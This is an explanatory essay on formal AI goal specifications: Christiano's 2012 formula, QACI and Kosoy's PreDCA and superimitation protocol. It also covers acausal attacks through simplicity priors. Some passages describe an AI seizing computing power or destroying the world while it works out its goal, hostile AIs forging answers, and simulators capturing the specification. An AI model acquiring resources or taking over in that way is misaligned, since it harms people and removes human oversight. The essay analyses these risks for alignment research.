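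The AI in this plan acts only once. Its designers give it an expression that defines a score between 0 and 1 for every possible action. The AI outputs the action it expects to score highest and then halts, and the designers carry out the action. An action is a string of bits, perhaps a command for a Linux computer. Leake expects the AI would almost certainly choose a command that builds and starts a better AI.

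Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* also considers scoring actions instead of worlds. An action's score would be how good a person would judge it to be after reflection. The person could decide during that reflection how to weigh the action's consequences, so the designers wouldn't have to define its expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)], beforehand.

**The stored question.** Suppose the user, a researcher called Maria, generates a very large random file, perhaps several gigabytes, and opens it. In the real world she sees noise and does nothing more. But she has resolved that if the file contained a readable question, she would think about it for about a week and save her answer in a second file. The formula defines what she would have saved. Because a long random string almost certainly occurs nowhere else, it can identify one place and time without any description of Maria, her computer or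 the Earth.

The formula also needs a mathematical universe in which to look for the file. Leake and Persson use a universal quantum Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any quantum algorithm given the right starting tape. If the laws of physics amount to such an algorithm, some tape produces the universe that contains Maria. The formula spreads weight over the steps of the computation, with step n getting a share proportional to 1/n². The thousandth step therefore gets a million times less weight than the first. If the share halved at every step, the thousandth would get more than 10^300 times less, and a universe like ours presumably needs far more than a thousand steps. Other rules would also work. A character in Leake's dialogue says "at some point you just have to pick something" when another asks why this one was chosen.

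**Locating the file.** Let w be a complete state of the universe and q the random file. The formula considers pairs of programs, f and g. The first splits the state into the file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau), and the second puts the state back together:

f(w) = (q, τ) and g(q, τ) = w

Suppose the universe were the eight bits 01101001 and the file were the three bits 101 in the third, fourth and fifth places. Then f would cut out 101 and leave the other five bits as τ. Given 111 and the same τ, g would return 01111001, a universe that differs only in the file's contents.

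Many pairs of programs can do this, including some very contrived ones, so the formula weights them. In outline, with q′ standing for any replacement file of the same length and w′ for the universe g(q′, τ), the weight is:

weight(f, g) = simplicity(f, g) × average over q′ of [shared past of w and w′ ÷ running time]

The simplicity term favours short programs and counts anything f and g share only once. The length of τ adds no penalty, because f reads τ from the world. The shared-past term favours programs that change the file and leave the past unchanged over programs that replace the file by producing an unrelated universe.

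Two more strings help pick out the right universe. Maria's team saves one before generating the random file and the other after generating it but before launching the AI. The strings could contain an explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The formula requires the state containing the second string to come after the state containing the question.

The formula now replaces the noise with a readable question, padded with zeros to the same length. In the resulting universe, Maria opens the file and finds the question. In Leake and Persson's text, this question is a request such as "return a good scoring of actions".

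**The signed answer.** The formula then searches the futures of that universe for Maria's answer. Maria attaches a signature, a long string calculated from her answer, because otherwise the formula would pick out whatever string was easiest to find. The formula favours signed strings that appear soonest after the question, partly to exclude forgeries by later AIs.

**From text to scores.** A further function reads the answer as an expression in a formal language and discards anything that doesn't define a score for each action. Different hypotheses about the starting state and the locations of the strings may lead to different scoring functions. In the simplest version, the formula averages them:

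Score(a) = Σ weight(h) × s_h(a)

Here h is a hypothesis and s_h is the scoring function it leads to. Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers for each question location, so that a hypothesis doesn't lose influence just because its answer is hard to find.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI can run only two commands. A prints a greeting and B erases a disk. To answer the replacement question, Maria has to score both. After a week, she writes in the formal language that A scores 1 and B scores 0, then adds the signature and saves the file.

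Suppose also that hypotheses with 90% of the weight lead to Maria's answer. The other 10% mistake some unrelated data for an answer that gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.8. Then:

Score(A) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93

Score(B) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The AI prints the greeting. Leake hopes that correct answers will outweigh random mistakes in this way, and regards strings planted by hostile AIs as the harder problem. But the outcome here depends on Maria's strong preference. If she had scored A at 0.95 and B at 0.9, and the mistaken 10% had scored them at 0 and 1, B would win by 0.91 to 0.855. A real AI could run a huge number of commands, and Maria would rate many of them almost equally.

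A week is also very little time to decide what a superintelligent AI should do, so QACI lets the answer contain further questions. Maria can return an expression that stands for "whatever I would answer if the file contained these notes" instead of final scores. The next Maria reads the notes, works for a week and passes on her own notes, until one of them returns a scoring function. Because the answer is mathematics, it can also refer to the result of a calculation that nobody could carry out, which gives Maria something like the unlimited computer in Christiano's formula.

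Every Maria starts from the same week of her life and knows only what is in the notes about the others' work, so she is much less likely than H to go mad from centuries of isolation. But a thousand years of reflection would require about 52,000 handovers, each limited to what one person can read and write in a week. An insight that takes more than a week to absorb might never be passed on, and a persuasive mistake could spread from one set of notes to the next.

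Leake proposes arranging the weeks in large branching networks, so that later versions of Maria can notice when an earlier one has failed, for example because a truck hit her. This protects against accidents that affect only some of the weeks, but it helps much less with a blind spot that Maria has in all of them.

Maria would also know immediately that she was in a hypothetical world, because in the real one the file contains noise. One of Leake's characters asks whether this might drive her crazy. Another answers that some people understand such situations well enough to act correctly anyway, and claims to be one of them. That may be true of a few people, but the plan then depends on choosing a user with very unusual philosophical views and correctly predicting their reaction.

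### What the text leaves undefined

Leake and Persson describe their formalisation as having "most critical details filled in", but in several places they list what a function must do without defining it.

The signature is the most demanding of these. Maria must be able to calculate it, but the AI must not, even "through superintelligently clever tricks". Ordinary cryptography doesn't provide this. Anyone can calculate a standard hash, which is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, though working backwards from it is hard. A secret key wouldn't help if the formula had to contain it, because the AI receives the formula. Leake and Persson suggest using a function that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to classical ones.

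The programs that search for the answer must also have too few computing resources to do the calculation. Otherwise a short program could make up an answer, sign it and output it as though it had been in the world all along. The AI would then pursue something that no person had written. Leake's dialogue suggests replacing the signature with a requirement that the search programs be agents trying to find the string "in the way we want", but someone would then have to define that phrase.

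The encodings are a much smaller problem. QACI has to turn mathematical objects into strings of bits, using what the text calls "some reasonable function", which must encode and decode quickly without wasting space. For example, it should write 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, instead of as a thousand tally marks. Any competent programmer could supply such a function. The choice still has some effect, because it changes how long the search programs take to run and therefore how much weight they get.

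The simplicity measure affects almost every weight in the formula. Leake and Persson give some general requirements for it, but they only sketch a version based on a universal Turing machine and don't say which machine. The choice of machine changes which programs count as simple, so two teams could follow the published text and write formulas that pick out different strings. Even a fully specified measure might favour hostile hypotheses, and Leake's post *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* treats this possibility as a crux for designing goals.

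Other parts are also provisional. Leake is not very confident in the model of physics and has asked for help from people who know the subject better. The rule for combining scores could be an average or a bargaining procedure called Rose. Leake and Persson hope Rose would make it harder for one scoring function to threaten the others. There is also no settled way to protect the answer if somebody launches a dangerous AI during Maria's hypothetical week.

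The 2023 text is a detailed plan for a formal specification that hasn't yet been finished. Even an oracle with unlimited computing power couldn't act on it until someone chose the missing functions, and some of those choices could change what the oracle did.

### The objection that nobody could compute it

No computer could evaluate either formula. Christiano's requires a computer with infinite memory and a search through all possible programs, while QACI sums over entire universes.

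In both proposals, as in the prime-counting comparison, the AI only has to estimate the result. Christiano argued, in a passage quoted in *formalizing value extrapolation*, that an AI could "still have well-founded beliefs about U". People who can't calculate U are confident that it would rank torturing humans very low, because they know it comes from a human being's reflection. If the AI can follow any reasoning that people can, it should reach the same conclusion.

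Leake's dialogue gives an everyday example. One character asks whether another, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. Answering by brute force would require computing the history of the universe from the beginning up to Shinji, but anyone who knows him can make a sensible guess in a second. An AI could also make such a guess, and could ask people for help if needed.

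This is a good answer to the objection that an uncomputable goal is useless, since people constantly act on beliefs about other minds. With primes, however, mathematicians also know how good their estimates are. The prime number theorem gives x/ln x as an estimate of the number of primes below x, which is about 72,400 for x equal to a million. The true number is 78,498, and the theorem implies that the percentage error shrinks towards zero as x grows. Nobody has a comparable theorem for estimates of what Maria would conclude after a thousand years of weekly notes.

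The 2012 discussion includes a more serious version of the objection. Suppose the formula contains a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data. The formula can first specify a brute-force search for the data that produces this hash, so it still defines the same H and U. The designers still know that U ranks torture low, because they know whose brain they scanned, but an AI that can't break the hash can't learn this from the formula. The designers' confidence depends on knowing where the formula came from, so the AI may not be able to share it.

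As a fallback, Christiano argued that the AI could notice that humans predict one another well, then borrow their methods or ask them. The critic doubted this too, because the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow human reasoning, and it might not have enough computing power at first to build one from brain scans. The critic also found it unclear what the AI would ask, or how people could answer when they have no formal definition of "torture".

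QACI has an advantage here because its designers plan to give the AI an explanation of the whole scheme, large amounts of human writing and perhaps a language model. These would give the AI plenty of evidence about where the formula came from and how people think. QACI's user also spends the first week in a familiar world, which should be easier to predict than a lone mind with an infinite computer. The AI must still connect this evidence to the mathematics correctly, and the later weeks may become as strange as anything in Christiano's formula.

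### What bad estimates would do

An AI that knows its estimate is poor might behave cautiously. According to Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an AI that is uncertain about the outcome of someone's reflection can be expected to act sensibly given that uncertainty. For example, it would have good reason to avoid irreversible steps that the person might later condemn.

But an uncertain AI also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it find out what the formula requires. One participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* warned that the AI "might eat the universe" if working out the answer took that much. Another described a kind of AI that eventually learns the right goal but might destroy the existing world before then. A third commenter thought that an AI capable of taking over the world for this purpose would probably also work out that it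 should do so without destroying anything, and was more worried that, with realistic computers, the AI would achieve nothing at all.

QACI reduces the danger before the AI acts, because its designers would isolate the machine and let it affect the world only through a single output. For the same reason, the AI cannot act, observe the result and improve its estimate. If the first command builds a successor, a mistaken belief about Maria's answer could become part of the successor's design. A commenter on Leake's dialogue thought these restrictions meant the AI would have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked at all. The commenter preferred a system that starts working gradually and that people can make only as capable as they need.

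Choosing the highest score also makes estimation errors worse. Suppose an AI estimates the scores of a million commands, some too high and some too low. The AI has probably overrated the command at the top of the list, and the longer the list, the bigger the expected mistake. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the related point that the person in Christiano's formula may settle on a utility function close but not identical to the right one. Maximising that approximation could lead to a very different world from maximising the right function.

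QACI's long chains of questions can compound errors too. If the AI had to predict each week separately, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 500 consecutive weeks right. This calculation overstates the problem if different notes lead to the same conclusion, or if the AI finds a shortcut to the final answer. But designers would need to show that such conditions hold before relying on the AI's estimate.

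Bad estimates count as failures of the machine rather than the specification, so a specification could pass the oracle test and still lead to disaster in practice. Because people will have to run the specification on real computers, they should prefer a definition whose value an AI can estimate from things it can already model well. This is a reason to base the definition on what ordinary people would say in ordinary circumstances, and to keep its hypothetical parts short.

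### QACI and Orthogonal since 2023

In *Orthogonal*, the announcement of the organisation's launch, Leake wanted its work to be the research that other organisations were buying time for when they restrained their own AI systems. On its donation page, Orthogonal calls QACI its "foremost agenda for the moment" and expects significant progress within "months to years".

In March 2026 the donation page still carried this text and reported no results. Leake's profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, still listed her as co-founder and head of research. Supporters continued to defend the idea after 2023. For example, *The formal goal is a pointer* (April 2024) explains why a formula of this kind might work, but it doesn't supply the missing signature function or simplicity measure.

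It is hard to tell how much work has continued in private. Leake planned from the start to restrict access to some of Orthogonal's writing, for fear that it would help people build dangerous AI, and marked several of QACI's open problems as possibly unsafe to publish on. The lack of public results is therefore only weak evidence that the research has stopped, but it leaves outsiders with only the incomplete 2023 version of QACI to evaluate.

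## How does PreDCA work out who the user is and what they want?

Christiano's formula and QACI both define the AI's goal through an answer that a person would give after thinking hard. In PreDCA, the AI instead infers what its user wants from what the user does, much as a spectator who doesn't know the rules of chess might work out, after enough games, that each player is trying to trap the other's king. The spectator already knows what a player is, but a formal specification can't use words such as "person", "does" or "wants". PreDCA therefore needs mathematical definitions of when a universe is running a program, when that program is an agent, what the agent wants, and which of the universe's many agents is the user.

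Kosoy presented these definitions in a 2022 talk. According to *PreDCA*, a write-up of the talk from the same year, designers could give the AI the formulas as written. As in QACI, the AI would only have to estimate the formulas' values.

### Hypotheses about physics and programs

The definitions rest on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel and discussed on the AXRP podcast in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Theorists usually model an ideal agent as Cartesian, meaning that it is sharply separated from its environment and each of its hypotheses is a way of predicting what it will observe. A physicalist agent's hypotheses instead describe the whole universe from the outside, including the agent itself.

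*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates the difference with an absurd hypothesis, that a physical constant will double as soon as every pixel in the agent's camera shows the same color. A simplicity prior over the agent's observations gives this hypothesis far more weight than it deserves, because "all pixels the same" takes very few bits to describe. A physicalist agent gives it very little weight, because in terms of physics the same event is a complicated arrangement of particles in one camera among countless other objects.

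PreDCA needs this outside view because the AI has to find its user in the world. Suppose the user is Nadia, a researcher who switches the AI on. A Cartesian AI would most naturally model her as a pattern in its camera images and keyboard input, whereas a physicalist AI would model her as a process in the universe that began long before the AI had a camera.

Each possibility the AI considers has two parts. The first, φ, is a complete description of the physical world. The second, γ, assigns an output to every program, and these outputs can be wrong. In some γ, for instance, a program that adds 2 and 2 outputs 5. The AI needs the incorrect ones partly because it can't run every program to find its output, and partly because PreDCA works by considering what the world would be like if a program had a different output. A hypothesis, Θ, is a belief about pairs of φ and γ, so it can link the two.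 For example, it might link a chess program's output to the movements of the pieces on a particular board.

The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns how the AI represents uncertainty. A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution and minimises its expected loss. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions, doesn't consider any of them more likely than the others, and minimises the worst expected loss across the set. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 4. A Bayesian who puts the chance of rain at 20% leaves the umbrella at home, because the expected loss without it is only 0.8. An infra-Bayesian who thinks the chance could be anything from 20% to 60% takes it, because the expected loss without it could be as high as 2.4.

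Kosoy uses sets of probability distributions because an AI has to be undecided about a program's output before it can sensibly consider whether the world depends on that output. With single distributions, she explains, the method for detecting programs would count almost every program as running. An AI that is part of the universe is also too small to hold a complete description of it, and a set of distributions lets the AI leave parts of the description open.

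### Which programs is the universe running?

To test whether a universe is running a program, the AI imagines that the program's output is different and considers whether the world would look different too. *PreDCA* gives the example of a prime-testing algorithm applied to 2^82,589,933 − 1, which is prime, so the algorithm returns "true". If someone is running the test and it returned "false" instead, their screen would show a different result. If nothing anywhere would change, the universe isn't running the program.

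The bridge transform expresses this test mathematically. It takes the AI's belief about physics and program outputs and adds a set α, which contains every γ that the physical world leaves open. If every γ in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe is running that calculation. If one γ in α gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that this would require that nobody had ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

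The exact definition concerns beliefs about triples (γ, α, φ), in which γ gives the true outputs. The bridge transform of Θ contains every such belief that meets two conditions:

1. The true γ is always a member of α.
2. Take any rule that replaces each γ with some γ′, discard the cases in which γ′ is not in α, and then ignore α. The remaining belief about γ′ and φ must be one that Θ already allowed.

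Under the second condition, the AI must stay uncertain about any output that the physical world doesn't determine. For example, it can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe computes it.

A program can also be partly detectable. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to a lamp being on if the output is 1, and 0.6 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.7 (0.6 for "on" plus 0.1 for "off"), so the transform allows a probability of up to 0.7 that the universe isn't running the program. If the lamp were on exactly when the output was 1, there would be no overlap, and the program would certainly be running.

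In this theory, utility functions are also about computations. They depend on which computations the universe runs and what they output, regardless of whether a computation happens in a brain or a computer. This is Kosoy's answer to the problem of changing ontologies, because the AI's φ can change from classical to quantum physics without affecting a goal defined over programs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that all physicalist agents have utility functions over the same domain, so "these two agents have the same goal" has an exact meaning.

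But this solution builds into the specification the philosophical theory that for a person to exist is for the universe to run a certain computation. Wei Dai's worry about the strong assumptions in Ku's formula applies here too. If the theory is false, an AI could replace people with programs that lack whatever made those people matter, and nobody would have lost anything by the AI's definition.

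### Telling an agent from a table

A universe runs an enormous number of programs, and few of them are agents. PreDCA measures how well a program H achieves a given goal by comparing it with random alternatives. Let H\* be the policy that H follows, meaning the rule that determines its action after any history of observations and actions. Let U be a candidate utility function, and let U(⌈H⌉, π) be the utility if policy π were in H's place in the world. Then:

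g(H | U) = −log Pr[ U(⌈H⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈H⌉, H\*) ]

Here π is a random policy drawn from a distribution ξ. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as H, then g is 10, using logarithms to base 2. Each further halving of that chance adds one. (The explanation under the formula in *PreDCA* mistakenly describes the chance that a random policy does worse. The formula itself agrees with Kosoy and Appel's original definition, which uses losses and so reverses the inequality.)

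A high g is not enough to show that something is an agent, because anyone can invent a goal that an object achieves perfectly. A table, for instance, is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. PreDCA therefore gives less weight to complicated goals:

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr[ U(⌈H⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈H⌉, H\*) ]

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The numerator is the simplicity weight, and the denominator is the same chance as before, 2^(−g), so the fraction equals 2^(g − K(U)). PreDCA uses the exponent, g − K(U), to measure how much of an agent the program is.

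Suppose the AI is trying to explain how Nadia spends her weekends in her garden. The two candidate explanations are that she wants healthy tomatoes (U1) and that she wants to be outdoors (U2).

| | U1: healthy tomatoes | U2: being outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the goal, K(U) | 12 bits | 5 bits |
| Random policies that do at least as well | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 4 |
| g | 10 | 2 |
| g − K(U) | −2 | −3 |
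| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 |

U1 is seven bits longer, which divides its weight by 128. But Nadia's success at growing tomatoes is 256 times less likely to be matched by chance than her success at being outdoors, so U1 ends up with twice the other candidate's weight. If these were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3.

However, there is always another candidate goal, doing exactly what Nadia does. Kosoy and Appel suggest using a simplicity prior for ξ. If the shortest description of her policy has n bits, the chance of drawing that policy is roughly 2^(−n). Describing the goal of following it also takes about n bits, so the two cancel. This empty explanation therefore gets a weight of about 1, more than U1 or U2, and the formula would not identify Nadia as a gardener.

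If she were a better gardener, and only about one random policy in a million (2^20) did as well, then g for U1 would be 20 and its weight would be 2^8, or 256. Wanting tomatoes would then be a much better explanation than the empty one. A program therefore has to score well above zero for its inferred goal to mean much. People have to pursue their goals so well that a description of the goal is clearly shorter than a description of what they do. The result also depends on ξ. A distribution that gave long, patternless policies as much weight as short ones could favour the empty explanation.

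Other researchers have combined simplicity with success in similar ways. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues (2018) that infers whether an observed system is an agent or "just a device". The method puts a simplicity prior on utility functions and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. PreDCA applies the same basic idea in a much harder setting, because the AI must first use the bridge transform to find the candidate programs in its model of the universe, rather than being given a system to observe.

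### Who could have stopped the AI?

After finding the agents, the AI looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. Nadia is a precursor because she could have gone home without switching the machine on. A colleague who could have cut the power and the manager who could have cancelled the project are also precursors. An agent that exists only because of what the AI does can't be a precursor, so the AI can't create a more convenient user for itself.

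The definition has a technical problem with hypotheses in which Nadia was certain to start the AI. Assuming that she didn't start it then produces a contradiction instead of a world without the AI. Kosoy proposed that the AI also consider vaguer versions of such a hypothesis, as long as their descriptions are not much longer. A version that leaves Nadia's choice open lets the AI consider both options.

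Nadia's past behaviour, like any finite record, fits infinitely many programs. *PreDCA* chooses the one with the highest g − K(U). The AI therefore makes the charitable assumption that Nadia would keep pursuing the goal that best explains her past, which gives her a definite policy for situations she has never faced.

The AI must then work out which precursor is the user. In Kosoy's first outline, the AI would serve all its human precursors by combining their utility functions. This required a classifier that could tell humans from animals, other AIs and hostile agents. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one, because it would require knowledge from outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain.

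She later suggested looking for one particular user by causal closeness, which leaves less for the classifier to do. Suppose the AI does something random, such as printing a random letter. Mutual information measures how much one could learn about the letter from what another agent observes shortly afterwards. Nadia, who is looking at the screen, sees the letter at once, and her next keystroke reaches the AI within seconds. A colleague in the next room may hear about it at lunch. The user is roughly the agent for whom this loop, from the AI to the agent and back, is shortest.

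The version in the talk identifies the user as an agent that is causally close to the AI when it starts up and has a value of g in the range expected for humans. The second criterion is meant to exclude far more intelligent agents that might try to pass as the user.

Causal closeness is a good choice for a formal specification because it doesn't require anyone to define "human", and designers can arrange it by controlling who is in the room. But it also makes whom the AI serves depend on where people are. If a technician starts the machine for Nadia while she watches by video from another city, the rule may well identify the technician as the user.

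Several candidates may remain after these tests. The AI then combines their utility functions, perhaps weighted by how strongly it believes in each, and chooses the policy it expects to score best. It counts only what the candidates wanted before it existed, so manipulating Nadia afterwards wouldn't make its goal easier to achieve.

### Physicalist superimitation

In 2023 Kosoy set out a revised design, physicalist superimitation, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a long survey of her research programme. The simplest version has these steps:

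1. For each hypothesis about the universe, identify all the agents.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user to score it.

The main steps are the same as in PreDCA, but Kosoy changed how several of them work.

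PreDCA aims for "superimitation", which means taking another agent's policy as input and pursuing the same goals significantly better. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually want a machine that does as well as the person, or better only because it makes fewer random mistakes. Kosoy wants a much larger improvement, which is difficult because the AI can infer a goal exactly only from someone who pursues it perfectly, and it could not do better than that person. With a less capable person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better.

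The design therefore has to specify where the AI's advantage comes from. Kosoy considered giving it extra senses and actions, but found this disappointing because it would make the AI better equipped without making it think better. She prefers to model the AI as having a faster computer than the user, or one that can run calculations the user can't. For example, if Nadia wanted a cure for a disease but couldn't search through a billion molecules to find it, an AI with the same goal could do the search.

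**The agency measure.** The new measure also has to account for what the agent believes. Someone who carries an umbrella on a sunny morning may like umbrellas or may expect rain, and behaviour alone doesn't always reveal which. In the 2022 formula, the beliefs were fixed in advance. The 2023 version searches for a goal U and a set of starting beliefs M together:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

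The minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by U, given the beliefs M. The formula uses the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent, rather than how often a random policy does. Suppose Nadia's policy takes 400 bits to describe, the shortest program that does as well by her goal takes 300, and her goal and beliefs together take 50. The measure is then at least 300 − 50 = 250 bits. Kosoy suggests reading it as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The goal of doing exactly what Nadia does would take about 400 bits to describe, so it would score about zero or less, as before.

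Kosoy only slightly preferred this version to a close variant that keeps the random policies, and she didn't know whether the two always give nearly the same answer. She chose the shortest-program version because she had established more about it, in particular that it allows policies of any complexity in which nearly all the bits contribute to agency.

**Finding the user.** The AI is now switched on in a room with one person, who can see everything it outputs. A camera lets the AI see much of what the person does. This creates a short, tight causal loop that the AI has with no other agent. Kosoy notes that the designers would have to make sure the room contained no other agents and set the threshold for agency correctly. Otherwise, the AI might mistake something else in the room, such as an insect, for a user.

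The list of steps no longer includes a test for human-level ability. Kosoy relies instead on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. If the conjecture is true and people reason enough like physicalist agents, the AI could not adopt a view of the world that its user would reject.

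**Combining possible users.** Kosoy thought that adding up utilities across hypotheses was probably not the best method, because it doesn't allow for acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who can't affect each other. She proposed Nash bargaining instead, with the policy from step 4 as the fallback if the bargainers fail to agree. Nash bargaining chooses the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over the fallback. Suppose the AI is unsure which of two people is its user. One policy would give each person a gain of 4, and a second would give one person 7 and the other 2. Adding the gains selects the second policy (9 against 8), while multiplying them selects the first (16 against 14).

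Another advantage of the product is that multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which option wins. This is useful because there is no natural unit for comparing different people's utilities. That problem still affects the fallback, which comes from adding utilities.

The agenda also states what a proof of alignment would have to show. An AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's own beliefs. These are only the beliefs the AI starts with. If Nadia and the AI start with the same beliefs and the AI then sees far more evidence, it will become better informed than she is, in a way she would endorse. PreDCA had no such explicit target, and without one it is hard to say what a proof about the protocol would establish.

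### Do people have utility functions to find?

The whole design assumes that Nadia has something close to a utility function, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values, and that people who debate which AI design to choose are therefore treating people as agents who choose according to their values. She compares this to the sun's center of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She would extend the simple model if it fails because people consist of several competing agents or want different things at different times.

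This is a reasonable way to start a theory. But an astronomer can estimate the error in the approximation, and it usually doesn't matter, whereas an AI that maximises a slightly wrong utility function could produce a very different world, as with Christiano's formula. Kosoy also doesn't think philosophical argument can settle the question. She wants to develop the theory and compare it with intuition and cognitive science.

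The designer also has to choose whether to model the user as a physicalist or a Cartesian agent. Most people probably reason in a partly Cartesian way, with their own experience at the center. If the AI is physicalist and the user isn't, someone has to translate the user's goals into goals about computations. Kosoy left this open in 2023, partly because of an unsolved problem with the bridge transform.

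### Computational superimitation

The original bridge transform could establish that a universe was running a program but could never rule it out. It always left open the possibility that the universe was running every computation. A goal in this framework therefore had to obey what Kosoy called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make a world worse. An AI with such a goal couldn't regard any world as worse than an empty one. Nadia, like most people, would prefer an empty world to one filled with torture, so no permitted goal could represent what she wants.

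*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaced the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one in April 2025. The new transform starts from the old one's results and keeps the beliefs in which the physical world leaves as many outputs open as possible. In effect, it counts a computation as running only where the physical facts require it. The remaining steps restore the mathematical properties the theory needs. An AI can now believe that the universe is not running a certain computation and have the goal of keeping it that way.

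The monotonicity principle was the biggest limitation of the earlier theory, and fixing this made the protocol easier to defend. In 2023, anyone who wanted to model people as physicalist agents had to explain how human values could satisfy the principle. Kosoy has since added a note to the agenda that this no longer seems necessary.

The 2025 article still called the protocol physicalist superimitation. By 2026 Kosoy had renamed it computational superimitation (COSI), and infra-Bayesian physicalism had become formal computational realism. The new names suit a theory whose basic objects are computations. The protocol's steps are still those of 2023, but they now use a bridge transform that can represent ordinary human preferences.

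The protocol also remains informal. Kosoy plans to first turn it into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power. She would then make the assumptions more realistic until people could conceivably build the system in "some utopian scenario", perhaps with a century to prepare and no competing AI research. A practical version would come only after that.

Most current work is on theory that comes before even the toy model. Kosoy is research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and her 2025 papers concern the general theory of how agents learn under uncertainty. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request to hire a third researcher, she described physicalist superimitation as one candidate for a protocol that the theory might eventually be used to prove safe. The request raised no money. In the 2023 agenda,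 she had ranked work on the protocol as "at best second priority" until the general theory was much more advanced.

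## Could the formula pick out the wrong person or be steered by someone else?

Christiano's 2012 formula, QACI and PreDCA all rely on a simplicity prior to pick out one person among countless candidates. In December 2011, four months before he published the formula, Christiano described several ways such a search could go wrong. All are forms of capture, in which the specification picks out something other than the intended user or is steered by something else.

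One hazard is that we may learn almost nothing about a person from the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. If the universe runs on short deterministic laws, a program could reproduce the record of that behaviour perfectly using only those laws, a starting state and an instruction for finding the person's words in the result. But Christiano's formula also has to connect the person to an imaginary computer and determine what they do with it. A model of a universe lacks the obvious place for new input that a model of a brain has. How "the person" responded would then depend on how the short program happened to handle new input.

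The other hazards come from a being with far greater resources that might be simulating the person. It could change the person's surroundings without the person noticing, and so control the result of any experiment on them. It might also realise that others were trying to learn from the person's behaviour, and shape that behaviour to influence those observers. Changing the measure of simplicity might remove some of the hazards, but Christiano saw no ready solution to all of them.

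### How outsiders could get into the formula

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four programs that could each predict what a certain person will type next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what the person types in their simulation. The fourth program need not be the longest, because the laws of a universe can be very short. Its long running time doesn't count against it either, because the Solomonoff prior (the standard version of the simplicity prior) depends only on a program's length.

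Xu compares this to an awkward version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the shortest way to write nearly any program in the awkward language is to type exec the long way and put a normal program in the quotation marks. If the awkward language had safety features, most short programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest way to specify a person's words might go through another civilisation.

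Christiano set out the full argument in 2016. It has four steps:

1. A short program runs a simple universe for a very long time, and intelligent life evolves there.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that anyone, in any universe, who uses a simplicity prior will give their universe some weight.
3. They look for people who are about to base an important decision on such a prior. They simulate those people's worlds and write correct predictions into some part of their own universe that a short program could easily read.
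4. When the important decision comes, they write whatever serves their own aims.

Researchers call this an acausal attack because the attackers have no physical contact with their target. The attackers don't have to exist, as long as a program describing them is short and fits the AI's data.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats needs no written instruction to switch, because the inhabitants decide for themselves when to cheat. On this argument, the switch doesn't make the program longer than one that stays honest.

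Xu also guesses how short the attackers' program could be. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few fixed rules, takes about 6 bytes in a favourable programming language. A starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid adds 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at intervals adds 2, for a total of 16. Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, and thinks the information behind an important decision would take at least a million bytes. Nobody has shown that an eight-by-eight pattern can lead to intelligent life, so the estimate mainly shows that a rich universe can have a short description.

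### Twenty bits

Suppose the program the designers intend takes 400 bits and an attackers' program takes 380. Both reproduce everything the person has ever said. The attackers' program gets 2^20, or about a million, times as much weight.

Christiano's formula uses only the simplest program, so the attackers would replace the person completely even if their program were simpler by only one bit. A formula that averages over hypotheses, as the simplest version of QACI does, is hardly safer. Suppose the person scores command A at 1 and command B at 0, while the attackers score A at 0 and B at only 0.01. If the person's hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight, the average is about 0.000001 for A and 0.01 for B. B wins by a factor of ten thousand, although the attackers barely favour it.

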